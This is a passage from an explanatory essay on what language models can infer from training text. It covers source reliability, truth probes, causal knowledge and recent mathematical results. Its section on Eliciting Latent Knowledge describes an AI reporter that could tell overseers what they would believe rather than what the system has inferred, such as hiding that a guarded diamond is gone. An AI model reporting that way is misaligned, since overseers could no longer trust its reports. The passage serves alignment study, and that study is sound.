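For the plausible claims, this isn't clearly a mistake in reasoning. If a claim is true, thousands of textbooks, articles and papers would normally agree on it, and the almanac calculation also fails when sources share their errors. Models make clearer mistakes when each source's reliability is obvious. *The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that none of the models it tested could keep an untrustworthy source from influencing a summary, even when told to ignore it.

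### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model might infer the truth and still not report it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system's internal activity might then encode that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the screen see nothing wrong.

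The owners want to train a reporter, an extra part that answers questions about what the system has inferred. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. One kind of reporter would translate the system's internal state into words. Another would work out what a person watching the screen would believe, and say that. Both would give the right answers throughout training, and their answers would differ only when the camera fools people. More examples of the same kind would not distinguish the two reporters, just as repeating a microwave reading does not separate temperature from emissivity.

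Language models already predict what people say, so the second kind of reporter may be easier to learn. The same problem affects truth probes. People label the training statements, so a probe could find a direction that represents "what a well-informed writer would say here". Two of the results above fit this reading. Ying and colleagues' probes treated "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and Slocum and colleagues found that plausible false claims came to resemble genuine knowledge inside the model.

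The unnamed city is some evidence on the other side. Nobody had written that City 50337 was Paris, so the models that named it had inferred this rather than repeated a belief. But no common belief contradicted the right answer. A harder test would use a question that most writers get wrong, even though the evidence in the text supports the right answer.

### What writing leaves out and what it preserves

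A model can't infer something that didn't affect any text. Writers seldom mention what readers already expect, such as that a sheep is white, and some things are hard to put into words.

Text often leaves out exact quantities. A recipe may call for a pinch of salt and a few minutes' frying, and a witness may say that a car was going fast. Even more is lost when many things happen at once, because a sentence describes one thing at a time. Recording the positions of 22 footballers and a ball 25 times a second for 90 minutes takes about 6.2 million numbers, while a match report has perhaps 800 words, most of them about the goals. Skills are even harder to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that cyclists balance by steering into a fall, though most of them could not tell you so, and that knowing the rule does not enable anyone to ride.

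Text preserves other things well. An instrument log contains exact numbers with times attached, and its observation operator is often simple enough to write in a manual. Scientific papers record what happened when someone deliberately changed something. These records answer part of an objection by Alaswad and colleagues, who argue that training on a fixed body of text teaches a model P(*Y* | *X*), how likely *Y* is when *X* occurs, but not P(*Y* | do(*X*)), how likely *Y* is when someone brings *X* about.

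P(*Y* | *X*) can differ a great deal from P(*Y* | do(*X*)). In many studies, women who took hormone therapy after the menopause had less heart disease than women who did not, partly because the women who took it tended to be healthier and wealthier to begin with. In 2002 a large trial that assigned the treatment at random found no protection against heart disease. Anyone who reads the trial report learns about P(*Y* | do(*X*)) without treating a patient. The reader still depends on which experiments people chose to run and publish, and researchers are less likely to publish a trial that found no effect.

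### Going beyond what people know

The training objective does not limit a model to what humans know, though some people doubt that a model trained on human writing could ever exceed it. If nine writers are each right about a question 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. A predictor that combined their answers could be more accurate than any of them. Some text is also harder to predict than to write. An author can multiply two large primes and print the product, followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a reader would have to factor it. This example shows that better prediction would require abilities beyond the author's, but it doesn't show that training will produce them.

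Two recent results in mathematics provide direct evidence that models can infer unstated facts, because neither result was in anything the models could have read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier, in May 2026, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

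Text prediction alone doesn't account for the proofs, because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A program can often check those answers, which gives the model feedback that it can't get from reading. Chadwick got somewhat similar feedback when he changed the gas. Mathematics is also unusual because a textbook can state all the assumptions from which a theorem follows. The proofs are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could discover an unknown particle from written reports.

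A historical experiment could test that more directly. Researchers could train a model by next-token prediction alone on text from before February 1932, when Chadwick announced the neutron. The text would include Ernest Rutherford's 1920 suggestion that a neutral particle might exist, and Curie and Joliot's report of protons leaving paraffin wax, which they attributed to photons. The researchers could then ask the model what had knocked the protons out, and use probes to check whether its answer matched what it had inferred.
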